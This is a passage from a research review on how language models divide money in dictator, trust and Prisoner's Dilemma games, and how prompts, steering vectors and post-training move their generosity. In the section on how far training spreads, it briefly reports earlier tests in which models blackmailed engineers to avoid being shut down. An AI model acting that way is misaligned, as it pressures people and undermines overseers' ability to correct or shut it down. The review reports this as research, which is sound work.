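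The measurements also differ from ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues calculated giving from the ten most likely next tokens, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared only two. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) instead scored a steered Qwen model's written answers and found that its stated reasons did not always match its choices.

Most of the detailed interventions used models with 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* applies sparse autoencoders to Llama 3.3 70B, so researchers could repeat the work of Zhang and colleagues on a larger open model. Newer models might well give different results. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, so any push towards cooperation in those models is too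 weak to affect the choice. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, cooperated often in Affonso's repeated games, even with neutral labels. Outside researchers can't look for the cause by intervening inside the model, because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights.

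## Is generosity easier to induce than selfishness?

Steering both increased and decreased Llama's giving, but one direction may be easier than the other. If post-training has made models considerate, making them more generous should be easier than making them more selfish, because selfishness goes against that training. Some experiments support this prediction and others show the opposite. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how generous the models were to begin with.

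### Measuring the asymmetry

A fair comparison needs three measurements of the same model on the same task: its giving share under a neutral prompt (n), under a generous instruction (g) and under a selfish one (s). The rise is g − n and the fall is n − s. The simplest test compares the two in percentage points. But a model that already gives a lot has little room to give more, so it also helps to divide each change by the room available:

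rise share = (g − n) / (c − n)

fall share = (n − s) / n

Here c is the ceiling, the most one could expect a generous model to give. The lowest possible gift is zero, so giving can fall at most n below the neutral level.

Zhang and colleagues measured 46.4% for Llama 3.1 8B under the neutral prompt, 49.1% when they called it generous, and 22.1% when they called it selfish. Selfishness was much easier to induce in raw points, since the selfish prompt lowered the figure by 24.3 points, nine times the 2.7-point increase from the generous prompt.

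The fall in giving covers 52% of the distance to zero. The rise covers 75% of the distance to an even split, but only 5% of the distance to giving away the whole $100. By this measure, generosity was easier to induce than selfishness if the ceiling is an even split, and far harder if the ceiling is $100. The two shares are equal at a ceiling of about $51.60, so generosity was easier to induce only if the ceiling is less than about $1.60 above an even split.

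Neither ceiling is clearly right. The rules allow a gift of $100, which is the natural counterpart of a gift of zero. But few people would call someone ungenerous for giving a stranger half. Like "selfish", the word "generous" doesn't specify an amount. An instruction to care only about the other player's payoff would set the ceiling at $100.

The neutral level matters as much as the ceiling. The table shows the same calculation for GPT-3.5 with the characters that Phelps and Russell gave it, and for Llama's trust game investments when Zhang and colleagues steered it with equal strength in both directions.

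| | Selfish → neutral → generous | Rise (points) | Fall (points) | Rise as share of distance to half | Rise as share of distance to everything | Fall as share of distance to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one adjective, dictator game | 22.1% → 46.4% → 49.1% | 2.7 | 24.3 | 75% | 5% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5, assigned characters, dictator game | 5% → 18% → 44% | 26 | 13 | 81% | 32% | 72% |
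| Llama 3.1 8B, steering, trust game | 2.8% → 16.4% → 43.2% | 26.8 | 13.6 | 80% | 32% | 83% |

In percentage points, generosity looks twice as easy to induce as selfishness in the two cases that start below 20%, but nine times as hard in the case that starts at 46%. Selfishness looks easier to induce in all three cases when each shift is measured as a share of the largest shift possible in that direction.

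The neutral level of giving also depends partly on the experimenter's choices. All of Phelps and Russell's prompts included a mild selfish goal, which probably lowered giving in their control group and left the kinder characters more room to exceed it.

Choices between two options can be measured on a third scale, log-odds, which needs no ceiling. The log-odds of a choice with probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, going from 50% to 73% is about as large a step as going from 90% to 96%, so a model that starts near one end isn't automatically at a disadvantage.

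In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) used log-odds to compare the effects of cues that differed only in which option they favoured. They asked models which of two groups of people to save from death, then added a cue favouring one of them, such as "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the group's name. They did the same with questions from a test of social stereotypes. Among cases where the model had no detectable initial preference, the two directions had significantly different effects in 44% of the rescue cases and 39% of the stereotype cases. The strength of the model's initial preference explained at most 17% of the variation in this asymmetry.

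Among the significant effects, 18% in the rescue task and 11% in the stereotype task went against the cue. The groups included pairs in which neither choice is kinder, such as men and women or left-handed and right-handed people. Lopsided responses are therefore probably common for reasons unrelated to prosocial training, and one between generosity and selfishness would not be enough to show that training caused it.

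### Personality statements in the system prompt

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, built a test of how far prompts can move a model toward or away from a trait. They listed one or more statements in the system prompt as the model's principles, then asked the model whether it would say other statements of the same kind. For agreeableness, a positive statement stressed treating people with kindness and respect, and a negative one described enjoying confrontations. The test covered 32 traits and six small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft.

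Llama 3 8B started at 0.978 for agreeableness on a scale from 0 to 1, so it could become only 0.022 more agreeable but 0.978 less agreeable. Miehling and colleagues call each of these distances a steering capacity. Their steerability index measures how much closer to one end the answers move, as a fraction of the whole scale.

On average, a single statement moved Llama 3 8B by 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative direction, and the other models also tended to move further in the negative direction. This isn't evidence that models are easier to make nasty than kind, for two reasons. First, the index divides by the length of the whole scale, not by the steering capacity, so like the comparison in raw points, it gives a lower score to whichever direction has less room. Second, "positive" only means more of the trait, so for psychopathy and narcissism, two of the 32 traits,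 the negative direction is the kinder one.

The test also measures how models describe themselves, which may not match how they divide money. But reporting the capacity in each direction would improve most experiments on generosity.

### Instructions with a clear target at both ends

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) come closest to a balanced test of instructions in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They gave three recent open models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.8 27B and Muse Glimmer 30B) personas that described in ordinary language what the model should value, including its own money, its partner's money, equality and the environment. Each model then played three kinds of social dilemma with a scripted partner and answered 15 sets of separate allocation questions.

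The researchers worked backwards from the choices to the preferences that best explained them. In their formula, the value a player puts on money is

(1 − a)X + aY

where X is the player's own money, Y is the partner's, and a is altruism. A player with an altruism of 0 cares only about its own money, one with 1 cares only about the partner's, and one with 0.5 wants the largest total, whoever receives it. The researchers estimated altruism together with other tendencies, such as planning only one round ahead, repeating the last move or choosing at random. This makes it less likely that they mistook a careless choice for a selfish one.

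| Estimated altruism | No instruction | Persona that values only its own money (target 0) | Persona that values only the partner's money (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social dilemmas | close to 0 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Allocation questions | about 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The models followed both instructions closely, and the selfish one slightly more closely. In the allocation questions, where they started near the middle, the two instructions moved them by almost the same amount. In the social dilemmas, they started near zero, so only the generous instruction could have a large effect. Results from the dilemmas alone would therefore give the false impression that generosity is much easier to induce than selfishness.

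These results deserve more weight than most because the models are recent and the instructions set clear targets for both selfishness and generosity. However, the figures are averages over personas that differed in their other priorities, and they are estimates from a fitted formula rather than amounts of money given.

Even when given personas that cared only about money, whether their own or the partner's, the models seemed to keep some wider concerns. In the allocation questions, they gave money only 63% of the total weight and the rest to equality or the environment. In the dilemmas, they gave money 98%. The allocation questions included choices about environmental causes, which may have prompted the models to treat the environment as important. A dictator game could not detect this kind of concern.

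Older models had more trouble acting altruistically than selfishly. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023), three models played dictator games after being assigned a preference. Their choices were always consistent with self-interest or equality when they were assigned those preferences, but they did poorly when told to be altruistic. Altruism may have been harder because it requires giving more than the even split that models often choose anyway.

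### Training in both directions

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) used further training instead of instructions to push models in opposite directions. They wrote matched sets of documents about the same 1,625 uses of AI. In one set, people mostly used AI to help others, and in another, they mostly used it to exploit others. They trained separate copies of two models on each set and had the copies play a trust game with $10.

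OLMo 3.1 32B originally sent a stranger $2.30. Training on prosocial documents raised this to $3.40, and training on antisocial ones lowered it to $1.10. The rise and fall are nearly equal in dollars, but the fall is a much larger share of how far the amount could have moved in that direction. Qwen3 32B sent more than its original version after either kind of training, so even the direction of the effect wasn't reliable. The documents described other people's motives rather than the model's own, so the results concern trust at least as much as generosity.

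### Playing selfish characters

The best-known support for the claim that selfishness is harder to induce comes from tests of role-playing. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Moral RolePlay, a test of how well models portray fictional characters. It has 200 characters at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. The prompt cast the model as an expert actor, described the character and the scene, and instructed the model to continue the story.

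A language model then judged the result. It listed each point where the portrayal didn't fit the character's traits and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score for a character was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

Here D is the sum of the severity ratings, M is the highest single rating, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the extra chances to lapse in longer dialogues. A character who spoke four times and had one lapse of severity 3 would score 5 − 1.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.8.

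| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The largest drop, 0.43, comes when characters start to put their own interests first. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which they think suppresses the behaviour such roles require. The pattern held whether the prompt said "you are" the character or "you are playing" the character. Reasoning before answering did not improve how models played egoists and villains.

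The drop is fairly small. The formula subtracts half a point for each extra lapse of the lowest severity, so the drop amounts to less than one additional minor lapse per egoist. Some of it may also come from the judge. If safety training makes it hard for a model to write a convincing egoist, it may also make it hard to recognise one.

Selfishness doesn't stand out among individual traits either. Characters labelled "selfish" had an average penalty of 3.44 among egoists and 3.52 among villains, which Yi and colleagues treat as evidence of a conflict with safety training. But characters labelled "loyal" had similar penalties, 3.43 among paragons and 3.74 among villains, even though loyalty doesn't conflict with safety training in any obvious way.

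The models sometimes failed by making characters too aggressive rather than too kind. In one scene, a manipulative queen confronts a suspicious king outside his tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned their battle of wits into a shouting match with insults and shoving, and the judge marked it down because the characters were no longer strategic. Some very unpleasant characters were also easy to play. Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive thug in *Trainspotting*, had a penalty of only 1.29.

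Moral RolePlay is therefore decent evidence that the models of 2025 were worse at portraying schemers than heroes, but it provides little evidence about whether they would act selfishly when told to. It has no neutral condition, so it can't show how far an instruction moves a model from its default. A model also doesn't need to be good at playing a character to keep $100. Most of the small models that Ferraz and colleagues tested chose the selfish split almost every time when given a ruthless persona, and many of them would probably be poor at writing a subtle villain.

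### Steering towards and away from altruism

Sun and Zhang provide the most direct evidence that generosity is easier to induce than selfishness, from steering Qwen 2.5 7B. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas and collected Qwen's answers under five altruistic and five self-interested instructions. Their altruism vector is the average difference in Qwen's internal activity between the two kinds of answer.

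Without steering, Qwen gave $15 of $100 in the dictator game. When Sun and Zhang added the vector at a strength of 3, Qwen gave $55. Subtracting the vector at strengths up to 2 made Qwen's choices slightly more selfish, but stronger subtraction increased Qwen's offers in both the dictator and ultimatum games.

The low default explains part of this. Qwen's gift could fall by at most $15, so even complete success in the selfish direction would have looked weak beside a rise of $40. But the low default doesn't explain why the offers went up again. Qwen's written reasons became more like those of a calculating player, as expected, even while it made larger offers. The word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per dictator-game answer at a strength of −3, compared with 0.2 times without steering.

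Strong steering also made the text less coherent. The usual gift was already small, so anything that made the answers more random would tend to raise the average. Effects opposite to the intended one are also common with this method. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of prompting a model to obtain a steering vector. All seven worked on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and often went in the opposite direction.

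Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that the late push towards "Cooperate" they found in Llama explains the asymmetry. In their view, steering upwards amplifies an already active process, while steering downwards can only suppress it. But their own measurements on Llama 3 8B show the opposite asymmetry.

| Steering strength | Probability of "Cooperate" | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.005 | −4.9 |
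| 0 | 0.393 | 0 |
| +5 | 0.509 | +0.5 |
| +10 | 0.821 | +2.0 |
| +15 | 0.974 | +4.1 |

At equal strength, steering towards defection had about ten times as large an effect in log-odds as steering towards cooperation. Even a strength of +15 moved the model less than −5 did. The text was also still coherent at −5, but not at the higher positive strengths. These two-word readings have limits, but they don't support the proposed explanation. Even if they did, a push triggered by the word "Cooperate" couldn't explain giving in a dictator game.

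### Adding a trait or removing one

A simpler explanation is that steering towards any trait works better than steering away from it. Sun and Zhang note that Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona vectors*, had already found this to be generally true. The traits in that study included evil and sycophancy. If this explanation is right, Qwen became generous easily because the vector was built for altruism, and a vector built for selfishness would make it selfish just as easily.

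In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering towards personality traits and misaligned behaviour worked at least as well as prompting for them, so a trait being bad doesn't seem to make it harder to steer towards. However, steering produced much less coherent text, with a coherence score of 49 compared with about 88 for prompting.

Amplifying a trait may also disrupt a model more than suppressing it. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that text quality in Qwen2.5 7B collapsed earlier and more steeply under amplification. Steering steps of +3 and −3 are therefore not necessarily equal in strength.

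The deflationary explanation can't account for all the results, though. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos built their vector for cooperation, and steering away from it was more effective than steering toward it. Zhang and colleagues' vector also worked in both directions in Llama. Llama started about as low in the trust game as Qwen did in the dictator game, yet steering still removed most of Llama's investment.

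A little algebra may explain why the two vectors behaved differently. If G is the change in a model's activity from neutral to generous answers, and S is the change from neutral to selfish answers, then both vectors are roughly G − S, because both research teams subtracted selfish activity from generous activity. Subtracting such a vector adds S and removes G.

S was probably small for Qwen. Sun and Zhang found that Qwen's answers under self-interested instructions were largely similar to its answers with no instruction, both in how altruistic they seemed and in how they aligned with the vector. The vector would then be mostly G, and subtracting it would mostly remove generosity that Qwen wasn't showing. For Llama, the selfish prompt changed giving nine times as much as the generous prompt did. If Llama's internal activity changed in similar proportion, the vector was mostly S, and subtracting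 it added selfishness directly.

This would explain why the selfish direction failed in one model and worked in the other, even if neither model resists being selfish. It is a guess, because neither team measured G and S separately.

### The missing test

The obvious test is to build a separate vector for selfishness. Researchers would collect generous, selfish and neutral answers to the same questions, then calculate one vector from generous minus neutral answers and another from selfish minus neutral answers. They would scale both vectors to the same length and test each by adding it, so that both tests add a trait rather than subtract one. None of the steering experiments on giving described here did this.

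The model should start well away from zero, as Llama does in the dictator game. The version of the game that also allows taking would leave more room for selfishness. Researchers should compare the vectors at equal loss of text quality as well as at equal strength. They should also include random vectors of the same length to check that the effects don't come just from disrupting the model.

If the selfish vector worked about as well as the generous one, the asymmetry Sun and Zhang found would mostly come from the difference between adding and subtracting a vector, and from Qwen's low default. If it worked much worse in several models with plenty of room to become more selfish, that would be the first good evidence that selfishness is harder to induce. For now, the balanced comparison by Abels and colleagues suggests that current models follow either instruction about equally well.

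## What post-training adds and whether it sets a floor

A model that follows selfish instructions well can still be generous by default, and some stage of its training must have produced that default. The usual explanation is learning from human feedback.

In *Playing games with GPT*, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) had GPT-3.5 play the dictator game and the Prisoner's Dilemma in June 2023. It cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people, and favored fair splits in the dictator game more than people do. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, who misidentify the model as GPT-4, report that Brookins and DeBacker attributed this to human feedback. The Chicago researchers who found an "altruistic mode" in the ultimatum game explain it similarly. In a summary of their work, the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute suggests that training models to be helpful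 and polite probably went too far. It attributes more ordinary, human-like fairness to the human text that dominates the training data.

These explanations are plausible, but neither seems to rest on a comparison with a base model. Brookins and DeBacker tested only GPT-3.5, and the institute's summary mentions no base model. Experiments on finished chatbots can't show which stage of training made them generous. GPT-3.5's generosity also seems to have depended on the prompt, since it gave only 18% in Phelps and Russell's control condition, where the prompt mentioned earning money.

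### Three routes to an even split

Training on human text alone could lead a model to split money evenly. A base model learns which words tend to follow others, and everyday writing about two people dividing money probably describes equal shares more often than any other division. The model could reproduce that pattern without having learned anything about kindness.

Models may also be recalling what they read about these particular games, which is a narrower version of the same idea. Their training text includes many descriptions of dictator games in which people gave away half, and many explanations of why rational players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Recalling this text could make a model generous in the first game and selfish in the second, which is roughly how most of Li and Shirado's reasoning models behaved. But models' choices don't closely match the published human results,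 so copying can't be the whole explanation.

Training a model to please human raters could make it more generous. A rater who compares "I'd keep it all" with "I'd split it evenly" may well prefer the even split, and the model learns that good assistants give such answers. Ratings on other subjects could have a similar effect, since a model that learned to sound considerate when giving advice might do the same in a game about dividing money.

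All three routes can lead to the answer "50", but they differ in when it should appear. If the tendency comes from human text or remembered experiments, a base model should already have it. If it comes from pleasing raters, it should appear or grow when the model learns from feedback. A tendency that comes only from remembered experiments should also disappear when the game is disguised. Both Llama 4 models stopped giving when Cook and colleagues turned the dictator game into a currency trade, although the disguise may also have removed the sense that anyone was sharing.

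### Before and after post-training

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured how strongly each layer of the base version of Llama-3-8B leaned towards "Cooperate" over "Defect", as they had for the tuned version. The reading for "Cooperate" passed 0.60 by layer 13, peaked near 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and stayed high to the end. The tuned version showed a similar rise but turned back towards "Defect" in the last layer. They conclude that the push towards cooperation comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning restrains it. They suggest that the model absorbed this push from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, but they present this as an interpretation, not a measured result.

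This is the opposite of what the usual explanation predicts, but the evidence is weak. It comes from one pair of small models and a prompt-generation procedure that the researchers have since replaced. A high reading for "Cooperate" may also reflect only the word's position in the prompt. When the researchers used neutral labels with the tuned model, the shape of the readings depended on which label came first, and "Cooperate" came first in the Prisoner's Dilemma prompt.

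*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison and looks at actual choices. It tested seven families of open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, using the base model, an instruction-tuned version, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards from each family. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds in several social dilemmas. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and included a selfish instruction to earn as many points as possible in the long run.

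The table shows how often the models cooperated when they could see the last 40 rounds. The figures are simple averages over four payoff settings.

| Game | Base | Instruction-tuned | Further trained on preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Donation game (pay a cost to benefit two others) | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Shared resource (take less than one could) | 65% | 31% | 23% |
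| Volunteer's Dilemma (one volunteer is enough for all) | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance game (joining pays if enough others join) | 87% | 76% | 78% |

The cooperation percentages mostly fall from left to right, mainly at instruction tuning, whereas they should rise if post-training had taught these models to cooperate. The exception is the Assurance game, where cooperation changes least, but there joining is also in a player's own interest as long as the others join.

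The base models weren't necessarily kinder, because some of what looks like cooperation is probably indifference to the payoffs. In the donation game, they donated 54% of the time whether the other players gained 2.4 times what the donor gave up or only 1.1 times, and a player choosing at random would donate about as often. Their choices weren't random in every game, though. They volunteered 81% of the time when volunteers gave up little and 70% when volunteers gave up a lot.

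Post-training may therefore have made the models more selfish, or only better at acting on the goal in the prompt. Either way, the result counts against the idea that post-training gives models a minimum level of cooperation. With such a minimum, a model should cooperate more than its base version under a selfish goal, but these models cooperated less.

Some of the drop also comes from how post-trained models react to each other. When Liu and colleagues extended the visible history from two rounds to 40, average cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 in the instruction-tuned models and 11 after the further training. They suggest that a model may stop cooperating after its partner defects, which gives the partner a reason to do the same. A few stray defections could therefore lead two copies of a fairly cooperative model to end up defecting against each other.

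One-round games avoid this problem, and in these Liu and colleagues compare instruction-tuned models with models that had further training. This is the closest test of the usual explanation, although the further training varied between model families and wasn't always based on human preferences. The further training raised contributions in the public goods game by almost 9 percentage points, fairly consistently across families. In the other five games with two options, the average change was between −4 and +3 points, and the families differed so much that the true effect could easily be zero. Learning from preferences may therefore make models slightly more cooperative in one kind of game, but even that increase disappeared in repeated play.

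Later training can also raise cooperation again. Liu and colleagues followed one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages. The stage after the one based on human feedback used reinforcement learning to improve instruction-following, and it raised average cooperation in both one-round and repeated games. Post-training apparently doesn't push these models in any single direction.

*Coopshift* doesn't include a dictator game, so the origin of the even split remains open.

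### Why base models seem to resist

A base model's generosity can appear to resist a selfish instruction because the model doesn't follow instructions. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-3, with and without instruction tuning, in games including the dictator game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. One prompt asked the model to play a game theorist who tries to do the rational thing. Such role-play prompts tended to have insignificant effects on the models without instruction tuning. Horton's selfish instruction also made no difference to the older versions of GPT-3.

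Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, including selfish ones. Comparing how much a model still gives when told to be selfish, before and after post-training, could therefore be very misleading. The base model might keep giving 40% regardless of the prompt while the post-trained version dropped to 10%, and neither number would measure how prosocial the model is. A fairer test would present the instruction in a form that the base model can also use. For example, both versions could continue a transcript in which a selfish player has already kept everything in several games.

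Studies of how well models predict people provide some indirect evidence on whether human text is a source of prosocial defaults. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how much probability models gave to the behaviour of about 208,000 participants in many kinds of experiments. Base models predicted the participants better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, about 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, but it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

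If models had simply absorbed people's sharing habits from text, base models should reproduce those habits best. Post-training may have replaced the variety in people's giving with one respectable answer, the even split. Binz and colleagues didn't test this for sharing games, and they found that more predictable answers couldn't explain the whole difference between base and post-trained models.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predict about 10,000 human decisions in strategic games, covering bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-option games. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. But in one-round games with two options, the post-trained model predicted better about four times as often as the base model.

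Shapira and colleagues argue that human raters reward "cooperative, fair, and socially appropriate" answers, so post-trained models learn to predict behaviour that people approve of. But in one-round games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium, which in a Prisoner's Dilemma is defection. This suggests that they learned the textbook answer, which doesn't necessarily make them prosocial. The models were also predicting people's choices, so their own might be quite different.

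### Training a model to be selfish

The most direct way to test whether post-training can change a model's generosity is to train the model further. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained one copy of GPT-4o to be self-interested and another to follow a moral rule.

They first measured GPT-4o's defaults in three games. In the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, the second player knows what the first has done. If the first has cooperated, the second might choose between 45 points each and a split of 90 for itself and 10 for its partner. The game ends there, so the second player has no strategic reason to cooperate. GPT-4o still cooperated 98% of the time, compared with only 31% of people in an earlier experiment with 112 participants. It was also much more willing than people to return money in a trust game, and changing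 the payoffs had little effect on its choices.

Lu and colleagues then wrote 400 training examples for each type of player, all of them sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas with different payoffs. Each example included a calculation of the best strategy. For the self-interested player, this was the strategy with the highest expected payoff, assuming that the partner cooperates about as often as people do. The moral player maximised

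(1 − κ)·A + κ·B

where A is that same expected payoff, B is what the player would earn if the partner used the same strategy, and κ is the weight on B, set to 0.5. The second term expresses Kant's idea that one should act only in ways one could want everyone to act.

| | People | GPT-4o | Trained to be self-interested | Trained on the Kantian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after the partner has cooperated | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
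| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Proposes an even split in the ultimatum game | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts an uneven offer | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

Training GPT-4o on 400 examples reduced its reciprocity from 98% to 0% in the game used for training. Such a large change from so little data suggests that earlier post-training had not made the behaviour hard to change.

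The Kantian copy seems to have learned more than a habit of being nice. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 45 points, and a player cooperates when moving first but defects when moving second. If everyone played this way, each would get 10 points when moving first and 90 when moving second. The average of 50 is more than 45, so the Kantian term favours defection by the second player. In this version, when its partner had cooperated, the Kantian copy cooperated only 32% of the time. When mutual cooperation paid 55 or more, it cooperated every time.

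The self-interested copy was much less consistent outside the decision it had learned best. A selfish player would never return money in the trust game, because keeping it always pays more, but the copy returned money 55% of the time, more often than people did. It did so in 77% of cases when keeping everything paid 90 points, but in only 33% when it paid 80. As a responder in the ultimatum game, the copy always rejected an offer of 15 points, although accepting would have left it better off.

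The model also always cooperated when it moved first in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though its own stated beliefs implied that defecting would earn more points. In one version, it expected a partner to cooperate 50% of the time after cooperation and 47% of the time after defection. Cooperating therefore had an expected value of 0.50 × 45 + 0.50 × 10 = 27.5 points, and defecting had an expected value of 0.47 × 90 + 0.53 × 15 ≈ 50. Lu and colleagues think the training set may have contained too many cases in which cooperating first was correct. By contrast, the model's even splits in the ultimatum game were reasonable for a selfish player, because it expected responders to reject at least half of its uneven offers.

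Lu and colleagues summarised all of these choices by estimating each model's "guilt", meaning how much it dislikes getting more than the other player. Cook and colleagues called this quantity α, and without the Kantian term, the same threshold of 1/2 applies, with an even split above it and keeping everything below it. GPT-4o's guilt was 0.61, and training on self-interest lowered it to 0.22, close to the human estimate of 0.24. (*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu, gives GPT-4o's guilt as 0.67, also above the threshold.) The formula therefore predicts that the retrained model would stop giving in a dictator game, but Lu and colleagues didn't run one. The prediction could easily be wrong, given how inconsistently the model behaved in the trust game.

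Other post-training can make a model selfish by default without anyone asking for this. Lu and colleagues gave the same games to OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, small reasoning models optimised for science, mathematics and coding. Cooperation fell to nearly zero except when the models had to accept or reject an offer. OpenAI post-trained both of these models as well as GPT-4o, so its post-training evidently doesn't always produce a generous default. The differences might also come from the models' size or pretraining.

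### How far training spreads

A floor would have to hold in situations that the developer never trained on, so it matters how far the effects of training spread.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training models not to misbehave. In earlier Anthropic tests, some models placed in fictional ethical dilemmas had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models on cases similar to the test improved their scores on it but not on separate audits of their behaviour. Training them to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

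Kutasov and colleagues didn't measure giving, but if the same pattern holds for sharing money, a model trained on even splits may be fair only in tasks that look like splitting money. A model trained on more general reasons for considering other people might be generous in many situations, including some where its developer didn't intend it to be.

The training by Lu and colleagues had surprisingly broad effects. Chen and colleagues report that the Kantian examples, none of which was about harmful requests, raised GPT-4o's score for resisting jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) from 0.22 to 0.84. A general loss of ability seems unlikely to explain the increase, because factual accuracy stayed about the same and the model didn't refuse more harmless requests.

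Self-interest also spread to some extent. Lu and colleagues asked the models about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger group of pedestrians. The self-interested copy was less willing to buy such a car when family members were at risk. The original GPT-4o consistently put others ahead of itself, and the Kantian copy gave the same answers whoever was in the car.

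Differences between companies also suggest that training matters. In Affonso's Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, the four frontier Anthropic models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time. Models from one company share a lot of their post-training, but they probably share much of their pretraining data too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training. Affonso also found that highly cooperative models didn't demand less than others in bargaining. If post-training did make them cooperative, it doesn't seem to have given them a general willingness to put others first.

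### What would count as a floor

A floor on giving can be defined as the lowest average giving share over all the instructions that an operator could write:

F = min g(p), taken over every possible instruction p

Here g(p) is the share that the model gives on average under instruction p, with the game and everything else held fixed. (For other kinds of consideration, g could be the rate at which the model cooperates, or the rate at which it tells the truth.)

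Researchers can test only some of the possible instructions, so the lowest giving share they find is an upper limit on F. The true minimum can't be higher than a value the model has reached. Zhang and colleagues measured 22% for Llama 3.1 8B, so the model's floor in their game, if it has one, is at most 22%. Testing more prompts would not change that limit unless one of them produced a share below 22%.

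A model may keep cooperating when told to be selfish even if its post-training doesn't prevent selfishness. Before training their copies of GPT-4o, Lu and colleagues described the model as purely self-interested in the system prompt, and it still cooperated a lot. Yet when Horton and colleagues told GPT-4o that it cared only about its own payoff, it took the option that paid it more almost every time. Horton's setup had only two fixed payouts to compare, so GPT-4o may have been unable to work out what selfishness required in Lu's more complicated games.

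Random sampling can support a weaker claim. Suppose researchers collected 300 system prompts at random from real businesses and none pushed a model's giving below 10%. They could then be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such prompts would do so, since if the true figure were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't establish a floor, because an operator who wants a ruthless agent will keep rewriting the prompt until one works, however rare such prompts are.

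A prompt can also appear to refute a floor by chance. If a model gives $50 with 40% probability and nothing otherwise, whatever the prompt, its true average is always $20. But if researchers try 100 prompts and collect ten answers for each, there is about a 45% chance that at least one prompt will produce ten zeros. They should therefore rerun the prompt with the lowest result before concluding that it removed the model's generosity.

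Searching for a floor may be nearly pointless when the money is imaginary. An operator could order the model to answer "0", and any model that follows instructions reliably would presumably comply, making F zero. A refusal would be much more interesting than residual giving, because the model would have understood the order and declined it.

The definition of a floor covers only instructions, but some operators can also fine-tune the model. Lu and colleagues changed GPT-4o with a few hundred examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. An operator who pays for additional training could still remove a floor that held against every system prompt.

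### What developers intend to protect

Developers do try to set floors, but for honesty and avoiding harm rather than for giving. For example, the limits on deception and serious harm in Anthropic's constitution for Claude are meant to hold whatever the system prompt contains.

None of them requires Claude to share money, nor does the constitution's guidance on negotiations. An agent can be honest and considerate towards a seller and still pay the lowest price the seller will accept.

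The Chain of Command in OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, and it doesn't in itself entitle the other side of a deal to any share of the money. An operator's instruction to bargain hard seems to be the kind of legitimate business instruction that both companies want their models to follow.

A limit on conduct could still make a model more generous as a side effect. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about the constitution changed behaviour in situations the documents weren't written for. A model that has learned to be considerate in general may also be more generous when it divides money.

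As Chen and colleagues point out, published principles also don't show how a trained model will weigh them against payoffs and competing interests. A rule against deceiving customers is easy to follow when honesty has no downside, so the informative tests are those where lying would earn the operator more.

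## How agents behave when ordered to make money

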